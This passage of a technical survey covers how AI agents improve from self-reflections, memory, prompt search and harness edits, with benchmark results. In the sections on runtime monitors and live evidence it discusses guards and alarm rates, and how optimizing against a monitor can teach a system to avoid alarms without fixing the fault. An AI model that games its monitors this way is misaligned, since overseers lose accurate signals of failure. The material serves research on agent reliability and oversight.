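Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, looked separately at the tasks that memory helped an agent solve and the tasks that memory made it fail. On a Minecraft crafting benchmark and a simulated science laboratory, lessons from failed runs gave higher scores than lessons from successful runs, and combining them gave the highest. But with lessons from failures alone, the agent failed 9.3% and 9.4%, respectively, of the tasks it usually solved without memory, more than with the other lessons.

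Some of those losses would have happened anyway. When Lee and colleagues reran the agent without memory on a wider range of tasks, it failed an average of 9.7% of the tasks it usually solved. To find losses caused by memory, they examined tasks the agent had solved in all three runs without memory but failed with one of five kinds of memory. A judge model traced 52% of these failures to a lesson the agent had followed, and the most common problem was that the lesson was wrong.

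In one crafting task, a lesson from a failed run wrongly ruled out a procedure that a lesson from a successful run recommended. An agent that had only the lessons followed the wrong one and failed. Another agent could also open the original trajectories. It saw there that the procedure had worked, and it completed the task.

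## Self-reflections

A self-reflection is a model's own written account of why a run went well or badly. The lesson that misled the Minecraft agent was a self-reflection in which the model drew the wrong conclusion from an accurate trajectory.

In a self-reflection, a model interprets existing evidence without adding new observations. For the sales agent, the evidence is the trajectory and the verifier's "fail". Suppose the model then writes, "I ran out of turns," but the trajectory shows that the agent chose to stop after fifty steps. A proposer that read only the reflection might raise the turn limit, which would not fix the failure.

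Information theory makes the point exact. Let $C$ be the cause of a failure, $\tau$ the trajectory, $f$ the feedback and $r$ the reflection. A given model writes $r$ from $\tau$ and $f$ alone, so

$$I(C; r) \le I(C; \tau, f),$$

where $I$ measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. The note can't reveal more about the cause than the evidence does. It can still be more useful in practice, because it is far shorter than a trajectory and can suggest what to do next time.

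### Reflexion

Systems that learn from their own notes go back to *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023). Its loop has four steps.

1. Attempt. The agent tries the task.
2. Judge. An evaluator decides whether the attempt succeeded. Depending on the task, it compares the answer with the correct one, applies fixed rules, asks a model, or runs tests that the agent wrote itself.
3. Reflect. After a failure, a model reads the trajectory, the verdict and any earlier notes, and writes down what the agent should have done differently.
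4. Retry. The agent starts the task again with the notes in its prompt.

The agent keeps only its last one to three notes and uses them to retry the same task. It starts the next task without them, so in these experiments the notes did not change the operating procedures.

On 134 simulated household tasks, the agent completed 130 within 12 attempts. A control agent that retried without notes stopped improving after about six attempts and finished about 22 percentage points lower. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, the method solved 91%, compared with 80% for GPT-4 alone. On MBPP, a similar set, it solved 77%, three points below GPT-4. The agent's own tests caused this shortfall, because programs that passed them were wrong 16% of the time on MBPP, but only about 1% of the time on HumanEval.

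Shinn and colleagues also removed parts of the method on 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust.

| Agent writes and runs tests | Agent writes reflections | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 60% |
| No | Yes | 52% |
| Yes | No | 60% |
| Yes | Yes | 68% |

Reflection helped only when the agent had test results to reflect on. Without them, the agent couldn't tell whether its program already worked, and it damaged correct ones. Each eight-point gap represents only four problems, so this is weak evidence, but later experiments found the same pattern.

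### GEPA: reflections that rewrite prompts

A reflection can affect later tasks only if the system stores it where later runs will read it. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan et al., 2025) stores it in the prompt. It divides the training tasks into a development pool and a validation pool, starts with a simple prompt, and revises it repeatedly until it has used up a fixed number of runs.

1. Choose a prompt from the pool of candidates.
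2. Run it on a small batch of development tasks. The system records the trajectories, the scores and any text that the scoring produced, such as compiler errors or the requirements that an answer failed.
3. Reflect. A model reads this material with the current prompt, works out which instructions helped or hurt, and writes a new version. If the system has several prompts, it revises them in turn.
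4. Run the new prompt on the same batch. If the score rises, the prompt joins the pool, and the system scores it on every validation task.

At the end, the system keeps the prompt with the best average validation score.

GEPA doesn't always revise the best prompt so far. For each validation task, it lists the prompts that share the top score. It discards any prompt that another one dominates, meaning that the other does at least as well on every task and better on some. If prompt $k$ then has the top score on $n_k$ tasks, GEPA chooses it with probability

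$$p_k = \frac{n_k}{\sum_j n_j}.$$

Suppose one prompt scores highest on 12 tasks and another, with a lower average, scores highest on 4 different ones. The weaker prompt still gets a quarter of the revisions, so the search can build on what that prompt does well.

The prompts GEPA produces are detailed. One task required two searches, the second to fill gaps left by the first. The starting prompt was only a request for a query. GEPA's version included an instruction not to paraphrase the question, with an example: if the first search found the population of a small parish but the question concerned the whole region, the model should search for the region.

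With the small model Qwen3 8B, GEPA raised the average score on six benchmarks from 45.2 to 54.9. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights, reached 48.9 with 24,000 runs per benchmark, while GEPA's budget averaged about 3,900 runs. GRPO did better on competition mathematics, scoring 38% to GEPA's 32%. With GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA gained 12.2 points, about twice as much as the best competing prompt-writing method.

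These gains came from both reflection and the way GEPA chooses which prompt to revise. On four of the benchmarks, a version that always revised the top-scoring prompt gained 6.1 points, while the full method gained 12.4. GEPA also used most of its runs to score prompts on validation tasks. It uses those scores to choose among prompts but does not pass them to the model that writes the reflections.

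### ACE: reflections that accumulate

A model that keeps rewriting its own notes can lose the information in them. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes an earlier system that had 66.7% accuracy on AppWorld when its notes had grown to 18,282 tokens. At the next step, the model rewrote the notes as 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, lower than the 63.7% it achieved with no notes.

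ACE avoids full rewrites by storing lessons as separate items in a "playbook". Each item has an identifier and counts of how often the agent marked it helpful or harmful. The agent attempts a task and marks the items it used. A second model call, the Reflector, extracts lessons from the trajectory and revises them for up to five rounds. A third call, the Curator, turns the lessons into a few new or corrected items. Ordinary code then merges these into the playbook and removes near-duplicates.

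ACE averaged 70.3 across two measures of success on AppWorld's normal test tasks with these small updates, and 56.9 when the model rewrote everything. The agent alone averaged 53.3. The separate Reflector contributed much less, raising the average over the full set of test tasks from 55.1 to 56.8. Going through the training tasks several times raised it to 59.4.

ACE can run with or without the correct answers, so it is useful for testing how much reflections depend on outside feedback. The table gives scores with the model DeepSeek-V3.1. In FiNER, the model labels items in financial reports with one of 139 types, and in Formula, it does financial calculations.

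| Playbook | AppWorld | FiNER | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 70.7 | 67.5 |
| Written beforehand, with correct answers | 59.4 | 78.3 | 85.5 |
| Written beforehand, without them | 57.2 | 71.1 | 83.0 |
| Updated during the test, with correct answers | Not reported | 76.7 | 76.5 |
| Updated during the test, without them | 59.5 | 67.3 | 78.5 |

Having the correct answers made little difference on AppWorld, because the apps return errors when the agent's code fails. FiNER gives no error signal when the model chooses the wrong label, and without the correct answers the gains there almost disappeared or became losses. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method depends on the quality of the feedback.

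This explanation fits Formula less well, since ACE gained 11 to 15.5 points on it without access to correct answers. A calculation may be easier for a model to check than a choice among 139 labels. The loss on FiNER also didn't recur with other models. Updating the playbook during the test, again without correct answers, raised GPT-5.1's score from 73.5 to 75.2 and GPT-OSS-120B's from 66.6 to 70.5.

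A playbook can still help when some of its lessons are harmful. When the researchers told the Reflector to write harmful lessons at every fifth step, FiNER accuracy was 76.1%, about two points below normal. Accuracy fell below the 70.7% baseline only when the lessons were harmful at every step. However, the other steps had access to correct answers, so good lessons could outweigh the bad ones.

GEPA and ACE differ on how much a prompt should contain. Agrawal and colleagues found that better methods tended to produce shorter prompts. ACE more than doubled the text that the model read per AppWorld task but scored 59.4, compared with 46.4 for GEPA. The right length probably depends on the task. An agent that must use hundreds of programming interfaces has more details to remember than one that answers trivia questions, and Zhang and colleagues expect short instructions to work better for some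 question answering. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a later method that also revises the procedure that writes the playbook. The method reached higher accuracy than ACE on the training tasks with 4.8 times fewer runs.

### The case against unaided reflection

Sceptics doubt that a model can learn from rereading its own answer when no test, tool or person has responded to it. Their argument has three premises.

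1. Such a reflection draws only on the task, the answer and what the model learned in training. The model had all of this, or produced it, when it answered.
2. A model that gave a wrong answer with these resources will often fail to recognize the error with the same resources.
3. Revision raises accuracy only if the model corrects more wrong answers than it spoils right ones.

The argument concludes that unaided reflection can't reliably improve a model's answers.

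The last premise is simple arithmetic, and it is more demanding than it looks. Let $a$ be the accuracy before revision, $c$ the chance that the model corrects a wrong answer, and $s$ the chance that it spoils a right one. The new accuracy is

$$a' = a(1-s) + (1-a)c,$$

which is higher than $a$ only if

$$\frac{c}{s} > \frac{a}{1-a}.$$

For self-reflection to improve the accuracy of a model that is right 95.5% of the time, the model must be more than 21 times as likely to correct a given wrong answer as to change a given right answer to a wrong one.

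*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) provided the first strong evidence that language models struggle to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. It tested models by having them answer questions, criticize their answers and answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 41.8%. The wrong options in these questions often look plausible, and a request for criticism may push the model towards one of them.

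Earlier papers had reported gains from the same procedure. Huang and colleagues reproduced them by using the correct answers to stop revision once the model was right, which sets $s$ to zero. GPT-3.5 then scored 89.7% on the common-sense questions. Under that rule, even random guessing would improve on multiple-choice questions. Huang and colleagues also traced Reflexion's gains in question answering to this use of correct answers. The objection doesn't apply to Reflexion's programming results, because there the agent relied on tests it had written.

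The paper also criticizes unequal comparisons. Having copies of a model debate raised accuracy on the mathematics problems from 76.7% to 83.0%, using nine responses per problem, but taking the most common of nine independent answers gave 88.2%. In a writing task, self-correction had looked useful only because the criticism prompt stated the requirements more clearly than the original prompt. When the original prompt stated them clearly, the model scored 81.8, and revision lowered this to 75.1.

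### Whether checking is easier than answering

*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) reports that self-correction works if the prompt doesn't suggest that the answer is wrong and the model's output isn't randomized. But Huang and colleagues had already tested both conditions together, with a prompt saying the answer could be "correct or incorrect", and accuracy still fell after two rounds, from 91.5% to 90.0% for GPT-4-Turbo and from 62.0% to 36.5% for Llama 2. The 2024 paper covers only four models and gives no error bars, so it doesn't settle whether self-correction works under these conditions.

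A model can catch some of its own errors because some answers are easier to check than to find. Finding two factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. The problem contains all the information needed to solve it, so a model that got it wrong needed more computation, which a second look provides. Checking is no easier for tasks such as recalling the date of an obscure treaty, where it requires the same fact as answering.

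Newer models do notice some errors as they work. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) planted mistakes partway through models' reasoning on mathematics problems. Models, including some that had not been trained specifically to reason, could recover within the same answer. However, a planted mistake is probably easier for a model to catch than its own, because its own comes from a misunderstanding it still has. Research on failure attribution also found that planted errors were a poor guide to natural ones.

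Recent models still miss many errors when they judge finished work. The code reviewers that Shen and colleagues tested accepted about half of the patches labelled wrong, even at high effort, though some of those labels were open to dispute.

The sceptical argument applies less widely to an agent that runs programs and reads their output, because its trajectory contains outside feedback even if no verifier scores the run. The argument still matters when the model has to decide for itself whether the whole task succeeded.

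### Memory built on the agent's own verdicts

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) builds a lasting memory from a model's judgments of past runs. After each task, a model reads the trajectory and labels the run a success or a failure, without access to the correct result. It then extracts strategies from successes and warnings from failures. When a new task arrives, the system finds the most similar past tasks and adds their lessons to the agent's instructions.

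On 684 web-browsing tasks, this memory raised the success rate from 40.5% to 48.8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 46.7% to 53.9% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On SWE-bench Verified, the same models gained 4.6 and 3.4 points. Lessons from failures contributed to these gains. On the shopping tasks, Flash succeeded 39.0% of the time without memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes alone, and 49.7% with lessons from both successes and failures.

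The judge's labels were often wrong. On the shopping tasks, where about half the runs succeeded, they matched the true outcome 72.7% of the time. To test how much this mattered, Ouyang and colleagues replaced the judge with true labels and flipped some of them at random. Success rates were similar for label accuracies between 70% and 90%, and highest with perfect labels.

A lesson can evidently be useful even when the label behind it is wrong. "Use the site's search filter" is good advice whether or not the run it came from succeeded. But random label flips are mild errors because they tend to cancel out over many tasks. A real judge may make the same mistake every time, such as accepting any confidently worded final message, and the memory would fill up with lessons that repeat that mistake.

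### Choosing a harness by the model's own preference

*Evolving Agents in the Dark* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents Retrospective Harness Optimization, which uses the model's judgment to diagnose failures and to choose which harness to keep. The method needs past trajectories but no verdicts on them.

1. A model rates the difficulty of past tasks and describes what made each one hard. An algorithm then picks ten that are difficult and unlike one another.
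2. The agent attempts each of the ten tasks three more times.
3. The model looks for mistakes within each attempt, such as false assumptions or stopping early. It also looks for disagreements between attempts, such as different plans or final answers.
4. From these diagnoses, it writes three candidate harnesses and runs each on the ten tasks.
5. It compares each new trajectory with one from the original harness.

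If $\tau_t^{(j)}$ is the trajectory of candidate $j$ on task $t$, and $\tau_t^{(0)}$ the original one, the candidate's score is its average preference rating over the ten tasks:

$$S_j = \frac{1}{10}\sum_t \text{rank}\left(t, \tau_t^{(j)}, \tau_t^{(0)}\right).$$

The system adopts the candidate with the highest score, provided that the score is above zero.

With GPT-5.5, one round produced large gains on test tasks. Pan and colleagues also tested the candidates that the model had not chosen.

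| Benchmark | Original harness | Average of three candidates | Weakest candidate | Chosen candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 59% | 79% | 73% | 78% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 71% | 74% | 71% | 76% |
| GAIA-2 (office and personal tasks) | 29% | 34% | 32% | 37% |

The preferred candidate beat the candidates' average score by two or three points on two of the three benchmarks and matched it on SWE-bench Pro. On all three, most of the improvement came from the diagnoses and the edits.

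The comparison between attempts mattered most. Without it, the pass rate on SWE-bench Pro was 56%, lower than with the original harness. The pass rate was 60% when the proposer received raw trajectories and no diagnoses. That seems to conflict with Meta-Harness, where raw trajectories helped a great deal and summaries hardly at all. But Meta-Harness's proposer could search its records over many rounds, while this one had a single round and used diagnoses containing comparisons that an ordinary summary lacks. On Terminal-Bench 2, all versions scored within three points of each other.

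These results don't contradict Huang and colleagues, because the agent had plenty of outside feedback from the computer. For example, it learned that the compiler for the language Go was in an unusual folder, and that leftover cache files could stop a patch from being applied. It then wrote a tool that finds such compilers and flags leftover cache files. Three attempts at the same task can also reveal errors that a single attempt would not, because if the task has only one right answer and the attempts give three different ones, at least two are wrong.

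### Asking agents about their tools

An agent can also report on the harness. *HarnessCompass* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) has the model write two reports after each failed task. For the blind report, the model reads the trajectory without the verdict and lists what was awkward about the harness and what tools would have helped. For the hindsight report, it sees the verdict and attributes the failure to the harness, its own reasoning, an ambiguous task or the environment.

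The blind report is a sensible precaution, because telling a model that it failed may prompt it to blame something. The system also checks each complaint against the trajectory. A complaint that an editing tool was confusing needs evidence that the model struggled with that tool, and a request for a new tool needs evidence of a gap that the tool would fill. The system then groups the complaints that pass this check by component and gives more weight to those that recur across tasks and appear in both reports.

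The researchers added parts of the method one at a time, using GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Verified. The proposer saw evidence from 50 development tasks, and the other 450 were test tasks.

| Version | Development tasks | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 54.0% | 51.6% |
| With a ban on task-specific edits | 62.0% | 58.4% |
| With the agent's reports as well | 66.0% | 55.8% |
| With a merging step as well | 66.0% | 60.4% |

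The reports raised the development score by the equivalent of two tasks but lowered the test score by about twelve. Complaints about a particular set of tasks apparently led to edits that suited those tasks. The merging step more than made up for the loss. It develops changes to code and to written guidance separately, starts from whichever version scored higher, and adds only the edits from the other that seem useful and don't conflict.

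Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the parts complement each other. But they added the merging step only after the reports, so the table can't show whether merging without the reports would have done as well or better. So although the full system did well, the case for asking agents about their tools remains unproven.

### Whether a reflection gives the true cause

Even when the model that writes a report also did the task, it writes the report afterwards from the trajectory and has no separate record of why it chose each action. It can also misread the trajectory or attribute its own mistake to the harness. HarnessCompass checks for these errors, but it uses the same model, GPT-5.4, which may repeat the misreading.

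An example from *Reflexion* shows that a reflection can help even when it is wrong about why the agent failed. The agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It found both on desk 1 and picked up the mug, but then went to desk 2, which had no lamp, and tried to switch one on. In its reflection, the model wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second attempt, the agent went to desk 1, again picked up the mug first, then switched on the lamp and succeeded.

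So the agent failed because it walked away from the lamp, not because of the order in which it searched. The useful part of the note was the lamp's location. Shinn and colleagues nevertheless present the case as a correct diagnosis of poor planning.

The mistake was harmless for a retry in the same room. But if a system stored the note as a general rule, later agents would learn to look for lamps before mugs, and the lamp's location, the one detail that had helped, would be useless in a different room. An acceptance test might miss the error because it measures whether an edit improves results, not whether the explanation behind it is true. Separating the effect of the search-order advice from that of the lamp's location would take another experiment, with each given to a different agent.

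## Runtime monitors and records from live use

A runtime monitor checks a run while it happens and can record, warn or intervene. A self-reflection comes after the mistake, and usually after the run has ended. For the sales agent, a monitor could detect at step 40 that total.txt still doesn't exist, while the agent has time to write it.

A monitor has access only to what the harness exposes, such as messages, tool calls and the state of the files. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025) points out that nobody can inspect a language model's full reasoning state, so a monitor has to work from the model's outputs and a few internal signals, such as probabilities.

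### Three uses of an alarm

When the alarm about total.txt goes off, the harness can intervene in the current run, for example by reminding the agent to write the file. It can also count the alarm toward a score, such as the share of runs that reach step 40 without an output file. Or it can pass the alarm to a proposer, which may write a lasting instruction to create the file first.

A monitor's intervention does not change the harness, and it can hide evidence from the proposer. If the monitor reminds the agent about a file it forgot and the run then passes, a proposer that analyzes only failed runs will miss that the agent keeps forgetting the file. The system therefore needs to log the monitor's alarms as well as whether each run passed.

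### Common monitors

Most monitors are simple, and their alarms often have innocent explanations.

| Monitor | Condition for an alarm | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Loop counter | The agent repeats a command, or makes many calls without finishing | A long task needs many similar calls |
| Budget limit | The run exceeds a cap on turns, time or money | The task is unusually large |
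| Effect check | A step did not change what it should have changed | The change takes time to appear |
| Policy rule | An action breaks a written rule | Someone authorized an exception outside the record |

The reminder after 50 tool calls in *Self-Harness* is a loop counter. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) limits a coding agent to 300 turns and one hour per task. The system also wrote its own monitor, which forces the agent to make one check similar to the verifier's before it finishes. When only this monitor and the rest of its component group were added to the starting harness, the pass rate rose from 69.7% to 71.9%. On the hard tasks it fell from 51.7% to 50.0%, and the agent used more turns.

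A monitor can look for unusual behaviour instead of checking fixed limits. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) recommends comparing an agent's actions and resource use with an established baseline. *ProbGuard* (2025) predicts violations. In its driving tests, it warned of them up to 15.84 seconds ahead at a threshold that caused no false alarms, and up to 38.66 seconds ahead at stricter thresholds.

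False alarms can outnumber real ones. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a test in which generic monitoring rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks on the benchmark AgentDojo, but also 29.3% of harmless runs. If one run in 100 contained such an attack, about one alarm in 42 would be real.

### Guards that change with use

A guard is a monitor that allows or refuses an action before it happens. Its designers can't foresee every local rule, so some systems revise the guard when users report mistakes.

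In *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026), a model turns such reports into written policies. When similar cases have different right answers, the system adds narrower policies. For example, coworkers may share information for routine coordination, but not a client's insurance details without a clear need. The guard uses a broad policy only after enough cases have supported it.

The researchers simulated deployment on three benchmarks and measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both wrong refusals and wrong approvals. The fixed guard scored 0.818, and the revised guard scored 0.962. When 20% of the reports were wrong, the revised guard still scored 0.917. Without the evidence requirement, it scored 0.854, losing most of its gain over the fixed guard.

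*VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) replaced written policies with executable rules. A model first describes each action in fixed fields, such as the recipient and the sensitivity of the data. A rule might block any action that sends confidential data outside the organization. After each round of feedback, a model proposes edits to the rules, and ordinary code rejects any set in which two rules could give opposite decisions about the same action. The system then looks for a set that corrects the new mistakes without reversing earlier correct decisions.

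A new rule stays inactive until it has enough support. If $s$ past cases agree with the rule and $c$ contradict it, the system estimates the rule's error rate $q$ as

$$q \sim \text{Beta}(1 + c,\; 1 + s),$$

and activates the rule when the median of this distribution is at most 5%. With no contradictions, the median is $1 - 2^{-1/(s+1)}$, so the rule needs 13 supporting cases. One contradiction raises the requirement to about 32, and two raise it to about 51.

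This standard is lenient because, under the model, a rule that has only just qualified has nearly an even chance of being wrong more than 5% of the time. The cases that inspired a rule also count towards its support, which makes the rule look more reliable than it is. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest counting only cases that arrive after the rule.

The guard reached an F1 of 0.86 on the actions its rules covered in a mixture of three benchmarks, compared with 0.80 for LiSA. Its updates made 3.8% of previously correct decisions wrong, compared with 8.5% for LiSA's. But the guard depends on a model to describe each action correctly, and a wrong description can lead to a wrong decision even if the rules are sound.

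F1 doesn't show how many errors are false alarms. *Membrane* (2026) reports false alarms separately for a guard with a memory that the system updates. With the memory, the guard refused 9.1% of harmless requests on one outside test set, down from 16.0%, but it still refused 33.5% on a harder set, down from 56.9%. On the first set, it blocked about the same share of plainly harmful requests with the memory (89.7%) as without it (89.5%), so it hadn't simply become more permissive.

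### Agentic Harness Engineering

In Lin and colleagues' system, a proposer can revise the whole harness. The same model, GPT-5.4, solves the tasks, analyses the runs and writes the edits. The starting harness has only a command line. Each round has five steps.

1. Run. The agent attempts all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2 twice.
2. Check the last edits. The system compares the new results with the effects that the proposer predicted in the previous round, and undoes edits that didn't work.
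3. Analyse. A debugging agent explores the trajectories and writes a report on each task, then an overview of them all. The proposer reads the overview first and can go back to the original records to verify a claim.
4. Edit. The proposer changes any of seven kinds of component, including instructions, tools, memory and middleware (code that runs between the agent's steps). Each kind has its own files, so the system can reverse one edit without disturbing the others.
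5. Predict. For every edit, the proposer records the evidence of failure, the suspected cause, the tasks that the edit should fix and the tasks that it might break.

The predictions let the system test a diagnosis. A proposer can always write a plausible reason for an edit, but the results can show that its list of predicted tasks is wrong. Lin and colleagues compared the lists with the results over nine rounds.

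| | Fixes | Random guesses at fixes | Breakages | Random guesses at breakages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of predictions that came true | 33.7% | 6.5% | 11.8% | 5.6% |
| Share of actual changes predicted | 51.4% | 10.6% | 11.1% | 5.4% |

The proposer predicted about half the fixes but missed nearly nine in ten breakages, so its list of at-risk tasks is a poor substitute for rerunning the tasks that already pass. Even a correct prediction doesn't prove that the edit caused the change, because a round can contain several edits and results vary between runs.

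After ten rounds, the pass rate rose from 69.7% to 77.0%. Adding only the new memory to the starting harness raised it to 75.3%, and adding only the new tools raised it to 73.0%, but adding only the new instructions lowered it to 67.4%. On hard tasks, the full harness did worse than the memory alone (53.3% versus 63.3%), apparently because several components made the agent repeat the same final checks.

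The main result comes from the best round, measured on the same 89 tasks that guided the edits. When Wang and colleagues tested this system on a separate pool of tasks, they found no average gain. Lin and colleagues' own transfer tests had mixed results. On SWE-bench Verified, the finished harness used 12% fewer tokens than the starting one but solved only two more tasks out of 500 (75.6% compared with 75.2%). It gained 5.1 to 10.1 points with models from three other families, but these tests used the original 89 tasks, so they show that the edits help other models without showing how well they work on other tasks.

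### Turning comments into tests

When no program can check an agent's work, the people who use or review that work can judge it instead. OpenAI's *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex* (2026) is a worked example of how to use their comments. Its agent reviews a fictional company's records for a possible buyer.

The agent first completes five runs. People and a model comment on the trajectories, and a model turns the comments into tests that developers can rerun. An optimizer called HALO then reads the trajectories, comments and test results, ranks possible changes to the harness, and writes up the changes for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to implement. A developer can approve each change before it takes effect, or automate the whole process once the tests seem trustworthy.

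One error the example anticipates concerns a security certification. A sales document describes the company as "SOC 2 complete", but the security records support only the first of two reports. A reviewer who notices the error corrects one answer, but a test based on the reviewer's comment can catch the same error in every later version of the agent.

The tests cover only what somebody noticed. They also come from the trajectories that the optimizer reads, so they are development tasks. The example uses five runs on invented data, so it shows how the procedure works but doesn't establish how much an agent would gain.

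AWS's *AGENTREL05-BP02 Facilitate reliable adaptation through evaluation-driven improvement cycles* advises developers to test changes to an agent offline and release them gradually, because an agent that modifies itself during live use can learn from noisy feedback and get worse for every user.

### Expert corrections at a supercomputing centre

In *AskALCF*, Jiang, Keceli and colleagues (2026) used real records from the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility, a supercomputing centre in Illinois. A chatbot there answers users' questions from the documentation, and a second program reads the logs and diagnoses bad answers. It checks whether the passages that the chatbot retrieved contained the answer and, if not, whether any document did. If no document did, someone needs to write one; otherwise, the search needs repair.

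Experts reviewed the program's diagnoses for 150 answers, giving the correct diagnosis and their reasons. A corrected label shows that the program made a mistake, and the reasons suggest which rule or instruction to change. A person then proposed one limited change at a time, naming in advance the cases it should correct and the control cases it should not affect. The researchers accepted three of the 12 changes. The first let a model overrule the program, but only on kinds of diagnosis that the model could check for itself.

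Agreement with the experts rose from 108 to 123 of the 150 answers, including a rise from 35 to 40 on the 52 answers set aside for testing. The gain of five on the test answers is small, particularly since rewording a prompt without changing its meaning altered 9 of 171 diagnoses in one trial and 11 in another. Nine of the 15 extra agreements came from the first accepted change. Those nine are more certain because the change reused stored model outputs, so variation from rewording could not have produced them.

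Jiang and colleagues also tested a new prompt meant to stop the chatbot from asking too many clarifying questions. On 288 real questions, one model asked for clarification 145 times with the old prompt, 128 times when the researchers reran that prompt, and 101 times with the new one. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute a drop of 44 requests to the new prompt, but the drop from the rerun was only 27. Cases in which the chatbot should have asked for clarification but didn't also rose, from four in the rerun to nine with the new prompt.

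The system can draft new documentation, but the owners must approve it before it reaches the live chatbot. None of its drafts has reached the chatbot yet, so the results come from offline tests.

### Why live evidence is skewed

Live records show the work people actually need done, but not a fair sample of the failures. A plausible but wrong total may not produce an error message the way a crash does. Users can complain only about errors they notice, and many won't report even those. Common questions can also dominate the record. In the supercomputing centre's logs, one opening question appeared 33 times.

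Even an explicit record of success can be wrong. Jiang and colleagues found that 18% of support tickets marked complete had not been resolved, while 319 resolved tickets had never been marked complete. A quiet period may also mean the logging has broken, so AWS recommends separate alarms for the system that collects the feedback.

Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, simulated the effect of uneven evidence on a program that screens credit customers. The simulation used no language model. Analysts reviewed every customer whom the program flagged, but only 5% of those it cleared. If $F$ is the number of false alarms and $M$ the number of customers whom the program wrongly cleared, the expected number of visible errors is

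$$V = F + 0.05M.$$

If an edit removes ten false alarms but wrongly clears 100 more customers, total errors rise by 90. But visible errors fall by about five, so the edit looks like an improvement.

In the simulation, a change in the regulator's interpretation made the old program flag too many customers. In one setting, a loop that accepted any edit with fewer visible errors cut the false-alarm rate from 36.9% to 2.0%, but the resulting program missed an average of 79.7% of the customers it should have flagged. When edits had to pass a test on fully labelled past cases, the loop produced a program with the same false-alarm rate that missed 1.8% of those customers.

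More generally, optimizing a system against a monitor can teach it to avoid alarms without fixing the behaviour behind them, as can happen with any measure that becomes a target. Randomly auditing cases that raised no alarm helps if the system accounts for how few it audits. In Akhtyamov's example, an audit would find only about five of 100 wrongly cleared customers, so each one found should count as 20. This estimate is correct on average but noisy because it rests on so few cases.

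Past cases also become misleading when the task changes. When Akhtyamov's acceptance test used labels from before the new interpretation, it rejected all 8,490 proposed edits. The exactly correct edit was proposed 470 times and rejected each time, because it counted as a mistake under the old labels. The test worked only after the simulation relabelled the old cases under the new rule. In a real bank, a person would first have to write that rule.

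## What gets changed, from notes to the improvement procedure

After getting evidence from a verifier, a trajectory or a monitor, a proposer has to choose what to edit. The table lists the options roughly in order of how much later behaviour each one affects, and shows how each could fix the sales agent that never wrote total.txt.

| What changes | Repair for the sales agent | What the change governs |
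|---|---|---|
| Stored note | "The March task needs its total in total.txt, not just on the screen" | Later runs that retrieve the note |
| Standing instruction | "Create the required output file first, then improve it" | Every run, as far as the model follows it |
| Skill or tool | A "save result" tool that writes the total to the named file and reads it back | Every run in which the agent uses it |
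| Control code | Code that rejects "finish" while the file is missing | Every run, whatever the model does |
| Improvement procedure | A proposer that looks for missing output files in every failed run | Every later edit |
| Model weights | Training on runs that saved their output | Every response, in any harness |

A skill ranks above a standing instruction because it covers a whole task, such as totaling a month's sales. A tool determines what the agent's actions do. But the order is rough, since a skill that agents never load has less effect than a one-line instruction they always follow.

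In *HarnessCompass*, Zhang and colleagues divide the harness more simply, into guidance and structure. Guidance is text for the model to act on (the prompt, tool descriptions, skills and memory). Structure is code and configuration, such as the tools themselves, sub-agents and the code that runs between steps.

A change that affects more runs isn't necessarily more useful. In Agentic Harness Engineering, new memory alone raised the pass rate more than new tools alone. But mistakes do more harm at the higher levels. A wrong note about the March task affects a few runs, while a "finish" check that always requires an output file would block every task that doesn't need one.

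### Prompt rules compared with code

Shah and Kathrotia tested whether written rules can replace code. Their agent, running Gemini 3.8 Flash, fixed bugs in the Python projects SymPy and Django. Other Gemini models proposed the edits. Every method started from the same 142-line harness, and every proposer read the same development trajectories.

| Method | Runs used in the search | Test tasks solved | Tokens per test task |
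|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 0 | 2 of 40 (5.0%) | 114,800 |
| Starting harness, best of three attempts | 0 | 2 of 40 (5.0%) | 237,600 |
| Added prompt rules | 24 | 1 of 40 (2.5%) | 60,500 |
| Unrestricted rewrite | 24 | 17 of 40 (42.5%) | 451,600 |
| Module-by-module changes with acceptance tests | 100 | 16 of 40 (40.0%) | 46,700 |

With the starting harness, most runs spent all 12 turns rereading large files, and the others finished without changing any code. The first added prompt rule banned finishing with an empty or untested patch. But on the Django tasks, the number of runs that ended with such a patch rose from three (15%) to six (30%).

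In the unrestricted rewrite, the proposer changed all four files at once, without validation tasks or a token limit. It raised the turn limit to 28 but left recent file contents and command output at full length. The text the model had to reread kept growing, and one run used more than 2.8 million tokens.

The module-by-module search changed one file at a time and tested each change on the development and validation tasks.

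- History: the new code shortened tool output older than two turns to its beginning and end, and added a status line about turns and edits. The acceptance test kept this change.
- Tools: the file viewer showed part of a file at a time, and "finish" no longer worked if the agent had changed nothing. The test kept this too.
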